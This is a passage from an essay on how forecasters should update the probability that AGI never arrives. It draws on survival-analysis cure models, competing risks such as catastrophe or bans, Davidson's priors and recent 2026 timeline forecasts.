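The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds on "never" start at q to 1 − q, and after t years without AGI they have grown by a factor of 1/S_u(t). With the constant hazard of 0.02 a year from the earlier examples, S_u(t) halves about every 35 years, so the odds double over the same period. A forecaster with q = 0.2 starts at 1 to 4, reaches 1 to 2 after 35 years and is at even odds after 69.

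| Years without AGI | S_u(t) | S(t) | Credence in "never" | Overall hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 0.607 | 0.685 | 29% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.494 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.308 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.215 | 93% | 0.1% |

At the start, the forecaster can't expect q to rise on average. There is a 49.4% probability that AGI will still be absent after 50 years, which would raise the credence in "never" to 40.5%, and a 50.6% probability that AGI will have arrived, which would reduce it to zero. The average is 0.494 × 0.405, or 20% again. Anyone who expects their credence to be higher on average in 50 years should raise it today.

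### Selection among patients, learning about AGI

The same expression, with π in place of q, gives the probability that a surviving patient is cured. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 494 are still event-free after 50 years, including all 200 cured ones. A randomly chosen survivor therefore has a 200/494 probability of being cured, which is also 40%.

The cure fraction was 41% for the Italian men diagnosed with cancer at ages 65 to 74. Toffolutti and colleagues estimate that 50% of them would not die of cancer before age 90 if nothing else could kill them. A man from this group who reaches 90 therefore has a probability of about 0.41/0.50, or 82%, of being cured, provided that other causes of death are as likely to kill cured men as uncured ones. Surviving to 100 would raise this only to 84%, because few of the remaining men would die of cancer in those ten years.

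The cured share of event-free patients rises through selection, because uncured patients relapse and leave the group. Waiting doesn't cure anyone, so the cure fraction of the original 1,000 patients is still 20% in year 50. A hospital that finds a cured share of 40% among its long-term survivors has no reason to revise π.

With AGI, there is no group for members to leave. If AGI is impossible, it was just as impossible before the wait. Only the forecaster's belief has changed, because the forecaster has learned from the wait. There is also no counterpart to π that stays at 20%. The old 20% was what the forecaster had reason to believe before the wait, and it would be a mistake to keep using it.

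A doctor who follows a single patient also learns over the 50 years. The patient was either cured or uncured from the start, but as the patient survives, the doctor's credence that the patient is cured rises from 20% to 40%, matching the cured share among survivors.

The doctor can also choose S_u(t) much more easily than the forecaster can. *Estimating the loss of lifetime function using flexible parametric relative survival models* lists several families of curves that statisticians use for uncured patients, including the Weibull, the lognormal and a mixture of two Weibulls. Statisticians can use hundreds of recorded deaths to choose among them. A forecaster has no past AGI arrivals to use, so they have to guess how fast S_u(t) falls, and the size of the update depends on that guess. With a hazard of 0.005 a year instead of 0.02, 50 years of waiting would raise q from 20% to only 24%.

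### Why the overall hazard falls

The last column of the table falls even though the hazard is always 0.02 if AGI will arrive. Let h_u(t) be the hazard on that assumption. The rate at which AGI arrives at time t, as seen from the start, is (1 − q)S_u(t)h_u(t), since "never" contributes nothing. Dividing by S(t), the probability that AGI is still absent, gives the overall hazard:

h(t) = [(1 − q)S_u(t)/S(t)] × h_u(t) = (1 − q_t)h_u(t).

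The part in square brackets is the forecaster's updated credence that AGI will ever arrive. After 50 years it is about 0.6, so the overall hazard is 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.012 a year. The hazard has fallen because the forecaster has become less confident that AGI is coming, not because AGI has become harder to build.

Engineers had seen this pattern in machines. In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan studied how long the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets ran between failures. The failure rate seemed roughly constant on any one plane, but in the combined records it fell the longer a system had been running, as if the equipment improved with use. Proschan's explanation was that some planes had higher failure rates than others, so the longest runs came mostly from the more reliable planes.

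Suppose that half the units in a large fleet are bad and fail at a rate of 10% a year, half are good and fail at 2%, and nobody replaces the failed ones. The average failure rate starts at 6%. After 20 years, 14% of the bad units and 67% of the good ones still work. Bad units now make up only 17% of the survivors, and the average failure rate has fallen to 3.3%.

Barlow (1985), *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, shows the same fall for an item whose failure rate is constant but unknown. Unless an engineer is certain of the rate at the start, the rate they predict falls as the item survives. If someone has a single unit from the fleet above and can't tell whether it is good or bad, their predicted failure rate is 6% at first and 3.3% after 20 years. These are the same as the fleet's rates, even though no units have left.

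Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version for separate trials, in which the predicted failure rate can only decrease. This version suits a forecaster who treats each year as one attempt at AGI, with a fixed but unknown probability of success. The hypothesis that AGI never arrives is then the case in which that probability is zero.

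Peter Sozou reached one curve by both routes in 1998, in a paper about why people value distant rewards less than immediate ones. A reward might disappear before you collect it. If it disappears at a known rate λ, the probability that it is still there after t years is exp(−λt). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out what Sozou did when the rate is unknown, which was to average these curves, weighting each by the probability of its rate. If the credences about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

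∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

The other way to get this result is to follow one reward and update the expected rate while the reward lasts. After t years, the expected rate has dropped from k to k/(1 + kt). Integrating this rate from 0 to t gives a cumulative hazard of ln(1 + kt), so the probability that the reward lasts t years is exp(−ln(1 + kt)), which is again 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.02, the reward has an even chance of lasting 50 years, and if it does, the expected rate has halved to 0.01.

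Proschan, Barlow and Sozou worked with rates that stay constant for each item. If h_u(t) grows, the overall hazard can rise even while the forecaster becomes more doubtful that AGI will ever arrive. From the formula for h(t), this happens whenever h_u(t) grows by a larger fraction each year than q_t × h_u(t). At q_t = 0.2 and h_u(t) = 0.02, growth of more than 0.4% a year is enough. So if more researchers and faster computers raised h_u(t) by 1% a year, both "next year" and "never" would become more likely for a while, and arrival after next year would become less likely.

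### A letter that may not be in the desk

As a searcher runs out of places to look, the chance of finding the object in the next place and the chance of never finding it can both rise. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked people to imagine looking for an important letter that an assistant had put away. The assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them.

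One student, whom Falk and colleagues tested separately from their main group, found an easy way to solve this. Each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the other 20% is like two more drawers that you can't open. The letter is equally likely at first to be in any of ten places. Each drawer you find empty rules out one place, and the rest remain equally likely.

| Drawers searched | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer | Letter is not in the desk |
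|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 (80%) | 1/10 (10%) | 20% |
| 1 | 7/9 (78%) | 1/9 (11%) | 22% |
| 4 | 4/6 (67%) | 1/6 (17%) | 33% |
| 7 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 67% |

The updating formula gives the same answer after four empty drawers. If the letter is in the desk, the probability of finding nothing in four drawers is 1/2, so the probability that the letter isn't in the desk is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. With each empty drawer, a searcher can reasonably become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer.

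The probabilities change differently if the searcher forgets which drawers they have opened and chooses one at random each time. After four failed attempts, the probability that the letter is in the desk is 70%, and the chance of finding it on the next attempt has fallen from 10% to 8.8%. After eight, these figures are 58% and 7.2%. This is again the constant hazard, in discrete form. Falk and colleagues point out that both probabilities fall towards zero in this version of the search.

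AGI research probably resembles both cases. Researchers remember many of their failures and don't repeat them, which is like closing a drawer for good. But nobody knows how many drawers there are, and a method that failed in 1990 may work on a computer a million times faster, so an empty drawer may not stay empty. A forecaster therefore can't simply assume that the chance of success rises as it does with the desk.

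### People who keep the probability at 80%

Falk and colleagues tested 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school. Each student answered two forms, one about the desk and one about a late-night bus. The bus had a 60% chance of still running and, if it was, an equal chance of arriving in each of the next six five-minute intervals. One form covered the probability of eventual success (the letter is somewhere in the desk) and the other the probability of success at the next step (the letter is in the next drawer). On one form students gave three numbers, and on the other they said only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

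No student got all three numbers right. Thirty-five correctly said that the probability of eventual success falls, and 27 correctly said that the probability of success at the next step rises, but only 12 got both right.

Most of the errors came from holding a probability constant, which students did on 81 of the 122 completed forms. On 43 forms the student kept the overall probability at its starting value, and on 38 the student kept the probability for each drawer or time interval constant. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Another compared the search to a lottery, where your chances are the same however many times you have played.

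Falk and colleagues suggest that the students treated the probabilities as "properties that belong to the desk", like its colour or size. Finding a drawer empty doesn't change the desk, so on this view it shouldn't change the probabilities either. The students had also learned in introductory statistics that a coin has no memory, and some seem to have applied this lesson too broadly. Unlike a toss of a fair coin, which gives no information about other tosses, an empty drawer gives information about where the letter is.

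The students' instinct to keep the number fixed would have been right for a cure fraction, because π describes a population and stays at 20% however many years the survivors remain well. A forecaster who treated q the same way would say 20% in 1956 and still say 20% in 2056, no matter what had happened in between.

The experiment had few participants, and what people write on a form may differ from what they would do at a real bus stop at one minute to midnight. Falk and colleagues also tested a remedy. They described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and included a drawing that made the 20% outside the search visible. A third of the responses from 54 new students were correct. Among a further 109 students, 44% answered correctly about the unlocked drawers as a group and 67% about the next drawer. None of these 163 students solved the bus problem immediately afterwards, although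 it needs the same calculation. Seeing where the "never" cases are evidently helps, but they are harder to draw in the bus problem.

### Sixty-four years of failure

Davidson applied this kind of updating to AGI in 2021. The model treated each year from 1957 as a trial with an unknown probability of success. If AGI is possible and its first-year probability is 1/100, the probability for the next year after one failure is 1/101, after two failures 1/102, and so on. The probability of failing in all 64 years to 2020 is therefore

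S_u = 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × … × 162/163 = 99/163,

because every other number cancels. This is about 0.607. With an initial weight of 20% on AGI being impossible, the weight in 2020 is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.607), or 29%.

Davidson ran the calculation for a range of first-year probabilities.

| First-year probability if AGI is possible | Probability of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, starting with 20% on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, starting with 0% on "impossible" |
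|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.94 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 0.82 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 0.61 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 0.43 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 0.23 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 0.12 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The fourth column rises and then falls. By 2020, someone who thought AGI would be easy has two reasons to revise their view, and their doubt about whether AGI is possible eventually outweighs their optimism about how quickly it would come.

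Davidson found the larger numbers in the third column implausible because 64 years of failure at something as ambitious as AGI shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that it is impossible from 20% to 67%. Davidson took this as a strong reason to use first-year probabilities below 1/20 and a weak reason to use ones below 1/100.

A forecaster can reasonably reject a starting assumption because of where it leads. A first-year probability of 1/10 implies that AGI, if possible, had an 88% probability of arriving by 2020. Someone who can't accept the 67% probably never believed the 88% either.

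The 67% also depends on allowing only two explanations for the long wait. Suppose the forecaster divides the 80% equally between a first-year probability of 1/10 and one of 1/1000. After 64 failures, the weight on "impossible" is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.4 × 0.123 + 0.4 × 0.940) = 0.32.

The wait now mostly lowers the probability that AGI is easy, and most of that lost probability moves to the slow hypothesis. Davidson did a similar calculation with no weight on impossibility, starting with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights were about 7%, 36% and 56%. A forecaster who leaves out the slow hypotheses will assign some of their probability to "impossible".

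The forecaster's confidence in their initial estimate of the difficulty makes a smaller difference. Davidson set this confidence with a number of "virtual successes", and Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example. With one virtual success, 100 failures lower a yearly probability of 1/100 to 1/200, but with ten they lower it only to 1/110, because the forecaster was more confident in the original figure. Using ten in the calculation above would raise the weight on "impossible" in 2020 from 29% to 32%, since a forecaster who is more confident in the yearly probability can attribute less of the wait to AGI being hard.

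The date when serious attempts began matters more. If they began in 2000, when computers were far more powerful than in 1956, only 20 of the failures count. With a first-year probability of 1/100, the weight on "impossible" then rises to just 23%. Davidson also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years. This makes sense because the estimate of q should depend on how many good opportunities for success have gone by. A few dozen people working on slow machines for a decade had fewer of these opportunities than thousands working on fast machines for a year.

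The 20% in these calculations covers only impossibility, so q would be higher if AGI might be possible but never built.

### Progress as evidence

A wait is only one kind of evidence, and Bayes' theorem treats the others in the same way. For any observation E,

new odds on "never" = old odds × P(E if AGI never arrives)/P(E if AGI will arrive).

Suppose, for simplicity, that AGI will arrive if it is possible, and that q, the probability that it never arrives, is 0.2. If AI then makes progress that was six times as likely if AGI is possible as if it isn't, the odds on "never" go from 1:4 to 1:24, and q falls to 1/25, or 4%. At a hazard of 0.02 a year, it would take about 90 years without AGI for q to return to 20%.

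In Davidson's calculation, a first-year probability of 1/100 and 69 years without AGI, through the end of 2025, bring the weight on "impossible" to 30%. Adding AI progress that is six times as likely if AGI is possible as if it is impossible would cut that weight to about 7%, easily outweighing the long wait.

The factor of six is invented, and it's hard to find a better one. Doctors can help estimate a similar factor by following thousands of patients after a scan and seeing how much more often those with a clear result stay free of relapse. A forecaster has no set of worlds in which AGI proved impossible, and so can't look up how often AI in those worlds learned to do mathematics.

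The forecaster can ask what each reason for "never" implies. Suppose the 20% is split equally between two reasons. The first is that machines can't do original reasoning. The second is that they can, but will always fail at work in which people and circumstances keep changing, which is closer to Landgrebe and Smith's view. When an AI model helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the first reason becomes very hard to maintain. But the proof doesn't surprise someone who holds the second, because a computer can check mathematics and the rules don't change halfway through. If the proof rules out the first reason and leaves the second as likely relative to AGI as before, q falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%.

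Further progress in mathematics would then change q very little, since everyone who still doubts AGI already expects that progress. Treating five mathematical breakthroughs as independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of six, would take q from 20% to about 1 in 31,000, which would be a serious error. A machine that ran a shop well for several years, or handled a difficult negotiation with people trying to outwit it, would be better evidence against the remaining doubt.

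A lack of progress can also be evidence. If AI systems had stopped improving in 2021 despite a tenfold increase in spending, a forecaster would have had good reason to raise q faster than the waiting formula alone would imply.

### Forecasts that moved closer

Davidson deliberately left out this kind of evidence, and in 2022 Epoch AI listed the omission among the model's main weaknesses. At the time, it seemed to make the near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were still so far from AGI.

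Davidson suggested that people who thought the state of AI in 2020 ruled out AGI for the next five years could count those years as failures in advance. This lowered the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Much of the drop came from removing five of the sixteen years in which AGI could arrive. If the 8.0% had been spread evenly over the sixteen years, the last eleven would have accounted for 5.5%.

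Those five years did pass without AGI by Davidson's definition, so someone who had learned nothing else would have entered 2026 with a probability of about 4.6%. Forecasters who had been watching AI moved their estimates in the opposite direction.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, revised its dates three times in 2026, each time after months in which AGI had not arrived. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. In November, their dates changed by much more.

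The November forecast comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the research. They also give a 35% to 65% probability that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. This standard requires more ability than Davidson's definition does, but it sets no limit on cost.

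Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

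Their model produces many possible histories of AI, and they then kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for replacing the best AI researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted progress was slower. The waiting formula also discards possibilities that don't fit what has happened, but the only evidence it uses is whether AGI has arrived.

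The February date may be unreliable. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and filtering its histories doesn't correct it. Lifland and colleagues recognise this and looked for explanations of the error, but reached no firm conclusions. They also used several simpler methods, mostly extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

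Other people have changed their minds for similar reasons. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports having thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After a few months of watching AI progress in fields where answers are easy to check, Patel expected it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Davidson's later work also moved from counting years to studying how AI might speed up its own development. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how AI that does AI research could produce a runaway feedback loop.

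In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the probability at about 20% that AI will overtake every human expert before 2029 through a feedback loop in which it rapidly speeds up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil disagrees mainly about the feedback loop. For it to work, AI would have to keep finding much better ways to use roughly the same computers and data, through many rounds of improvement, before running out of ideas. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in that, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

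A forecast with a median arrival date of 2040 is compatible with any probability of "never" up to 50%, so the evidence behind the forecast is more useful than the date for estimating that probability. AI that speeds up research would be evidence against the view that machines can't do original technical work. It would be much weaker evidence against the view that the obstacle to AGI lies in jobs that depend on unpredictable people, so some reason for doubt would remain.

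The earlier a forecaster expects AGI, the more its continued absence should raise q, their probability that it never arrives. Suppose two forecasters both have q = 4% today. If AGI ever arrives, the first gives a 95% probability that it does so by the end of 2040, and the second gives 50%. If 2041 begins without AGI, the formula raises q to 45% for the first forecaster and 8% for the second. In practice, the first should also consider that AGI may just be slower than they thought, as in Davidson's case with a first-year probability of 1/10, and so should end up below 45%. The reason for the wait would matter too, because if governments had stopped the research in 2027, AGI would be absent in 2041 whether or not it was possible.

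## Impossible, or possible but prevented

A mixture cure model assumes that every unit's status is fixed at the start. It can account for the possibility that AGI is impossible, because if no machine could ever do people's work, that was already true in 1956. Extinction, a permanent ban or the abandonment of research would happen at a later date, and AGI could arrive before then, so a forecaster who wants to allow for these events needs more than a mixture cure model.

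Statisticians call events competing risks if the first to happen rules out the others. *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) gives accidents, theft and natural disasters as examples from insurance. A car destroyed in a wildfire, for example, can no longer be stolen.

Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, define two quantities for such events. The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which one kind of event happens among units that have had no event of any kind. The cumulative incidence function is the probability that this kind of event has happened by time t. If AGI has a constant hazard λ₁ and a preventing event has a constant hazard λ₂, the cumulative incidence of the preventing event is

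I₂(t) = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)).

The fraction is the probability that the preventing event comes before AGI, and the other factor is the probability that one of the two has happened by time t. As t grows, I₂(t) approaches λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), the probability that AGI never arrives.

### A sceptic and a pessimist

Suppose two forecasters both start with q = 0.2. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, the sceptic gives its arrival a hazard of 0.02 a year and thinks nothing will prevent it. The pessimist is sure that AGI is possible and gives its arrival the same hazard, but also gives a hazard of 0.005 a year to a catastrophe that would permanently prevent it. The pessimist's q is therefore 0.005/(0.02 + 0.005), which is also 0.2.

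| Year | AGI has arrived | Catastrophe has prevented it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 4.4% | 77.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 28.7% |
| 100 | 73.4% | 18.4% | 8.2% |
| 200 | 79.5% | 19.9% | 0.7% |

These are the pessimist's probabilities at the start. Suppose 50 years pass with neither AGI nor a catastrophe. The sceptic's q rises to 40%, by the usual updating formula. The pessimist's q is still 20%, because the two hazards have not changed. It's like two people rolling dice until one of them gets a six. However long they have been rolling, each is as likely to win as at the start.

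The two forecasters disagree about what the wait means, even though the pessimist's curve also has a floor. The pessimist's probability that AGI is still absent at time t is 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−0.025t), which is the same mixture formula. Larson and Dinse (1985), in *A Mixture Model for the Regression Analysis of Competing Risks Data*, wrote competing risks in this form, giving each type of failure its own weight and distribution of times. According to *Vertical modeling* (2015), several statisticians later turned Larson and Dinse's model into a cure model.

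The formula is correct, but a careless forecaster could misuse it. If the pessimist spent 50 years on a remote island and then heard only that AGI had not arrived, q would rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.287), or 47%. Most of that 47% would be the probability that a catastrophe had already happened. People elsewhere would know whether one had, so they should stay at 20%.

Another forecaster might think the danger is temporary, perhaps because people will be able to engineer dangerous viruses for some decades before defences catch up. Suppose the preventing hazard is 0.01 a year for 30 years and then zero. At the start q is (0.01/0.03) × (1 − exp(−0.03 × 30)), or about 20%, and it falls with each safe year.

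| Years with neither AGI nor a catastrophe | Sceptic | Pessimist | Temporary danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% | 9% |
| 30 | 31% | 20% | 0% |
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 0% |

So a forecaster who reports only q = 0.2 hasn't given enough information to work out what q should be in 30 years.

### Holding both doubts

A forecaster can be both sceptical and pessimistic. If they give a 10% probability to AGI being impossible and otherwise accept the pessimist's hazards, their probability at the start that AGI never arrives is q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%.

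Fifty years then pass without AGI or a catastrophe. A catastrophe could have happened whether or not AGI was possible, so the absence of one doesn't favour either hypothesis. The absence of AGI is evidence that AGI is impossible, and raises the probability of that from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−1)), or 23.2%. If AGI is possible, there is still a 20% probability that a catastrophe will come first.

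| | At the start | After 50 years with neither |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 23.2% |
| AGI is possible, but a catastrophe prevents it | 18% | 15.4% |
| AGI will arrive | 72% | 61.4% |

The total probability of "never" has risen from 28% to about 39%, entirely because the forecaster now thinks AGI is more likely to be impossible. The probability that AGI is possible but prevented fell slightly, because the forecaster is now less sure that AGI is possible.

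The answer depends on whether the preventing event could also happen in a world where AGI is impossible. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, reviewed 26 models that combine cured units with competing risks, and found that they define "cured" in two ways. In eight of them, a cured unit is immune only to the main event, so a patient cured of cancer can still die of a stroke. The calculation above uses this definition, which suits extinction because extinction could happen even if AGI were impossible. In the other 18, a cured unit is immune to every event in the model. This definition would suit a ban that governments adopt only once AGI is visibly close, since they would never adopt it if AGI were impossible. Fifty years without a ban would then be further evidence that AGI is impossible, and q would rise to 42% instead of 39%.

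### Cured, or dead of something else

Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, think that medical researchers often use a cure model when they should be studying competing risks. In their example, 1,406 patients had bone marrow transplants for acute myeloid leukaemia, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. If an analyst treats the deaths as censored, the relapse curves flatten after about ten years, and a mixture cure model estimates that 84% of patients aged 30 or under and 87% of older patients are cured.

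The older patients seem to do slightly better, although the difference could easily be chance. But they died in remission at about 2.2 times the rate of the younger patients. Putter and Andersen find it more plausible that older patients tend to die in remission than that they tend to be cured. Similarly, if we could survey a hundred planets that never built AGI, we would want to know on how many the engineers had died before they could build it.

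The cure model also overstated how many patients relapse. It implied 16% in one age group and 13% in the other, while the observed figures, which allow for deaths, were 14% and 11%. Its figures describe a hypothetical world in which nobody dies in remission. Koller and colleagues found that mistakes of this kind were common. They reviewed 50 clinical studies from leading journals, and 35 had at least one problem with competing risks.

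Forecasts of AGI can have the same problem. The pessimist gives AGI a 57% probability of arriving within 50 years. If we assume that nothing prevents AGI, that probability rises to 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods. The experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey made this second kind of forecast, because they had to assume no major disruption to science.

It isn't always clear what the hypothetical world is like, either. Koller and colleagues ask what survival would be if nobody died of lung cancer. If this were because a new drug cured the cancer, deaths from heart disease would stay about the same, but if it were because everyone had stopped smoking, those deaths would fall too. Similarly, a world without an AI ban could be one where people trust the laboratories, or one where rival governments race each other and won't sign a treaty. AGI might arrive at very different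 times in the two.

### When research speeds up or slows down

The probability that AGI is prevented can change even if the dangers that could prevent it stay the same. Koller and colleagues describe an imaginary drug trial in which patients die of lung cancer at a hazard of 1 and of other causes at a hazard of 0.5, so a third eventually die of other causes. A drug that halves the lung cancer hazard raises this share to a half. The drug doesn't make the other causes more dangerous, but more patients live long enough to die of them.

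Similarly, if the hazard of AGI fell from 0.02 to 0.01 a year, the pessimist's q would rise from 20% to 33%. If the hazard rose to 0.2, q would fall to about 2%. Rapid progress in AI can therefore lower q even for someone who never doubted that AGI was possible, because it leaves less time for something to prevent AGI.

This assumes that the preventing hazard stays at 0.005, which may be wrong if powerful AI frightens governments into banning it or helps someone cause a catastrophe. If both hazards grew tenfold, AGI and disaster would come sooner, but q would still be 20%.

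### How long a ban lasts

Competing-risk models usually treat each event as final. Extinction is final, at least for anything humans might have built, but a ban lasts only as long as governments keep it in force.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines superintelligence to include any AI system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would therefore cover much of what people call AGI. Individuals who broke it could get up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the ban would be permanent but that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

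Even if the bill passed, a later Congress could repeal it, despite the word "permanently." American law also doesn't bind most foreign laboratories, which is presumably why the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Other proposals include a condition for ending the restrictions. The same bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill's text, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes a call from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a ban on superintelligence, not to be lifted without strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Someone who expected all these measures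 to succeed could still have a q close to zero if they also expected the conditions to be met one day.

Suppose the pessimist's preventing event is a ban, still with a hazard of 0.005 a year, and that bans last 50 years on average before governments repeal them. The hazard of AGI is zero during a ban and returns to 0.02 afterwards. If governments eventually repeal every ban, q is zero, because research always resumes. The bans only add delay, raising the average wait for AGI from 50 years to 62.5.

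If instead a share s of bans is never repealed, then

q = 0.2 × (s + (1 − s)q).

There is a 20% probability that a ban comes before AGI. The ban is permanent with probability s. Otherwise it is eventually repealed and everyone is back at the start, with the same 20% probability of another ban before AGI. The probability q that AGI never arrives is then 2.4% if s = 0.1 and 11% if s = 0.5. A forecaster who counted every ban as "never" would say 20% in both cases.

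Even a temporary ban can contribute to "never" if humanity goes extinct while it is in force. With an extinction hazard of 0.001 a year, the probability of extinction during a 50-year ban would be about 5%. People who want a ban generally think that AI is a likely cause of extinction, and if they are right, the ban could lower the total risk of extinction.

### Giving up

Research can also stop because people lose hope or run out of money, but this too is often temporary. Machine translation lost its funding and later recovered, and people can now translate a menu with a phone.

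Economists have studied when a rational researcher should give up. In a standard bandit model, the researcher has one project that may or may not be capable of success. Each failure lowers their confidence, and eventually they stop, even though the project may have been capable of success.

Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, reach a different conclusion by giving the researcher infinitely many projects. With probability p, exactly one project leads to success, and each is equally likely to be that one; otherwise, none does. Project costs range from low to arbitrarily high, and the researcher chooses which projects to try in each period. They prove that the researcher either never starts or never stops before succeeding.

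To see why, suppose the researcher planned a final round. They would try every project worth trying, up to one whose cost equalled its chance of success times the value of the prize. If all these projects failed, each untried project would become slightly more likely to be the right one, as with the unopened drawers in the search for a letter. The next project would cost only slightly more than the last, so it would now be worth trying, and the researcher would have been wrong to stop.

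With p = 0.8, there is at least a 20% probability that the search goes on forever, because there may be nothing to find. But the researcher searches less and less each period, with the amount falling towards zero, so an outsider might find it hard to distinguish this from giving up. Benkert and Letina suggest measuring how intensively people search, not just whether they are still searching.

An endless search doesn't guarantee success, even if success is possible. With p = 0.8, the cheapest 1% of projects has a 0.8% chance of containing the right one. Failures raise the chance for another 1% of the projects, but never above 0.01 × 0.8/0.2, or 4%. The researcher will therefore never try projects so expensive that 1% of them would cost more than 4% of the prize. If the one successful project is among these, the researcher will search forever without finding it. AGI could fail to arrive in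 this way even if it is possible and nobody bans or abandons it.

The model has a single researcher, a prize of fixed value and costs that never change. In AI, the cost of trying an idea falls as computers improve, so a project that nobody can afford now may be cheap in 2050. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) describes another kind of partial abandonment, in which a researcher stops thinking of new approaches but keeps working on the old ones because the work costs nothing. AGI would be abandoned for good only if every laboratory gave up and nobody ever started again, even with much cheaper computers. That seems much less likely than a long lull.

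### Whether survival is evidence of safety

The pessimist's q stayed at 20% because the pessimist knew the hazard of a catastrophe exactly. A more realistic forecaster might think hazards of 0.001 and 0.02 a year equally likely. If the hazard of AGI is 0.02 a year, q would be 4.8% with the low catastrophe hazard and 50% with the high one, for an average of 27%. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be much more likely under the low hazard, so after those years the forecaster would give it a 72% probability, and q would fall to 17%.

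One objection is that nobody can observe their own extinction. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone who looks back over the 50 years will find that it didn't happen, however dangerous those years were. Survival would then be weak evidence of safety, or none at all, and q should stay at 27%.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make this argument mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to around 1,000. Suppose that a disaster has probability P in some period, and that humanity would survive it with probability Q. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the disaster happened, given that we are here, is

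PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The true probability of the disaster is 5.5 times what survivors would expect to find in their history. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history-based estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

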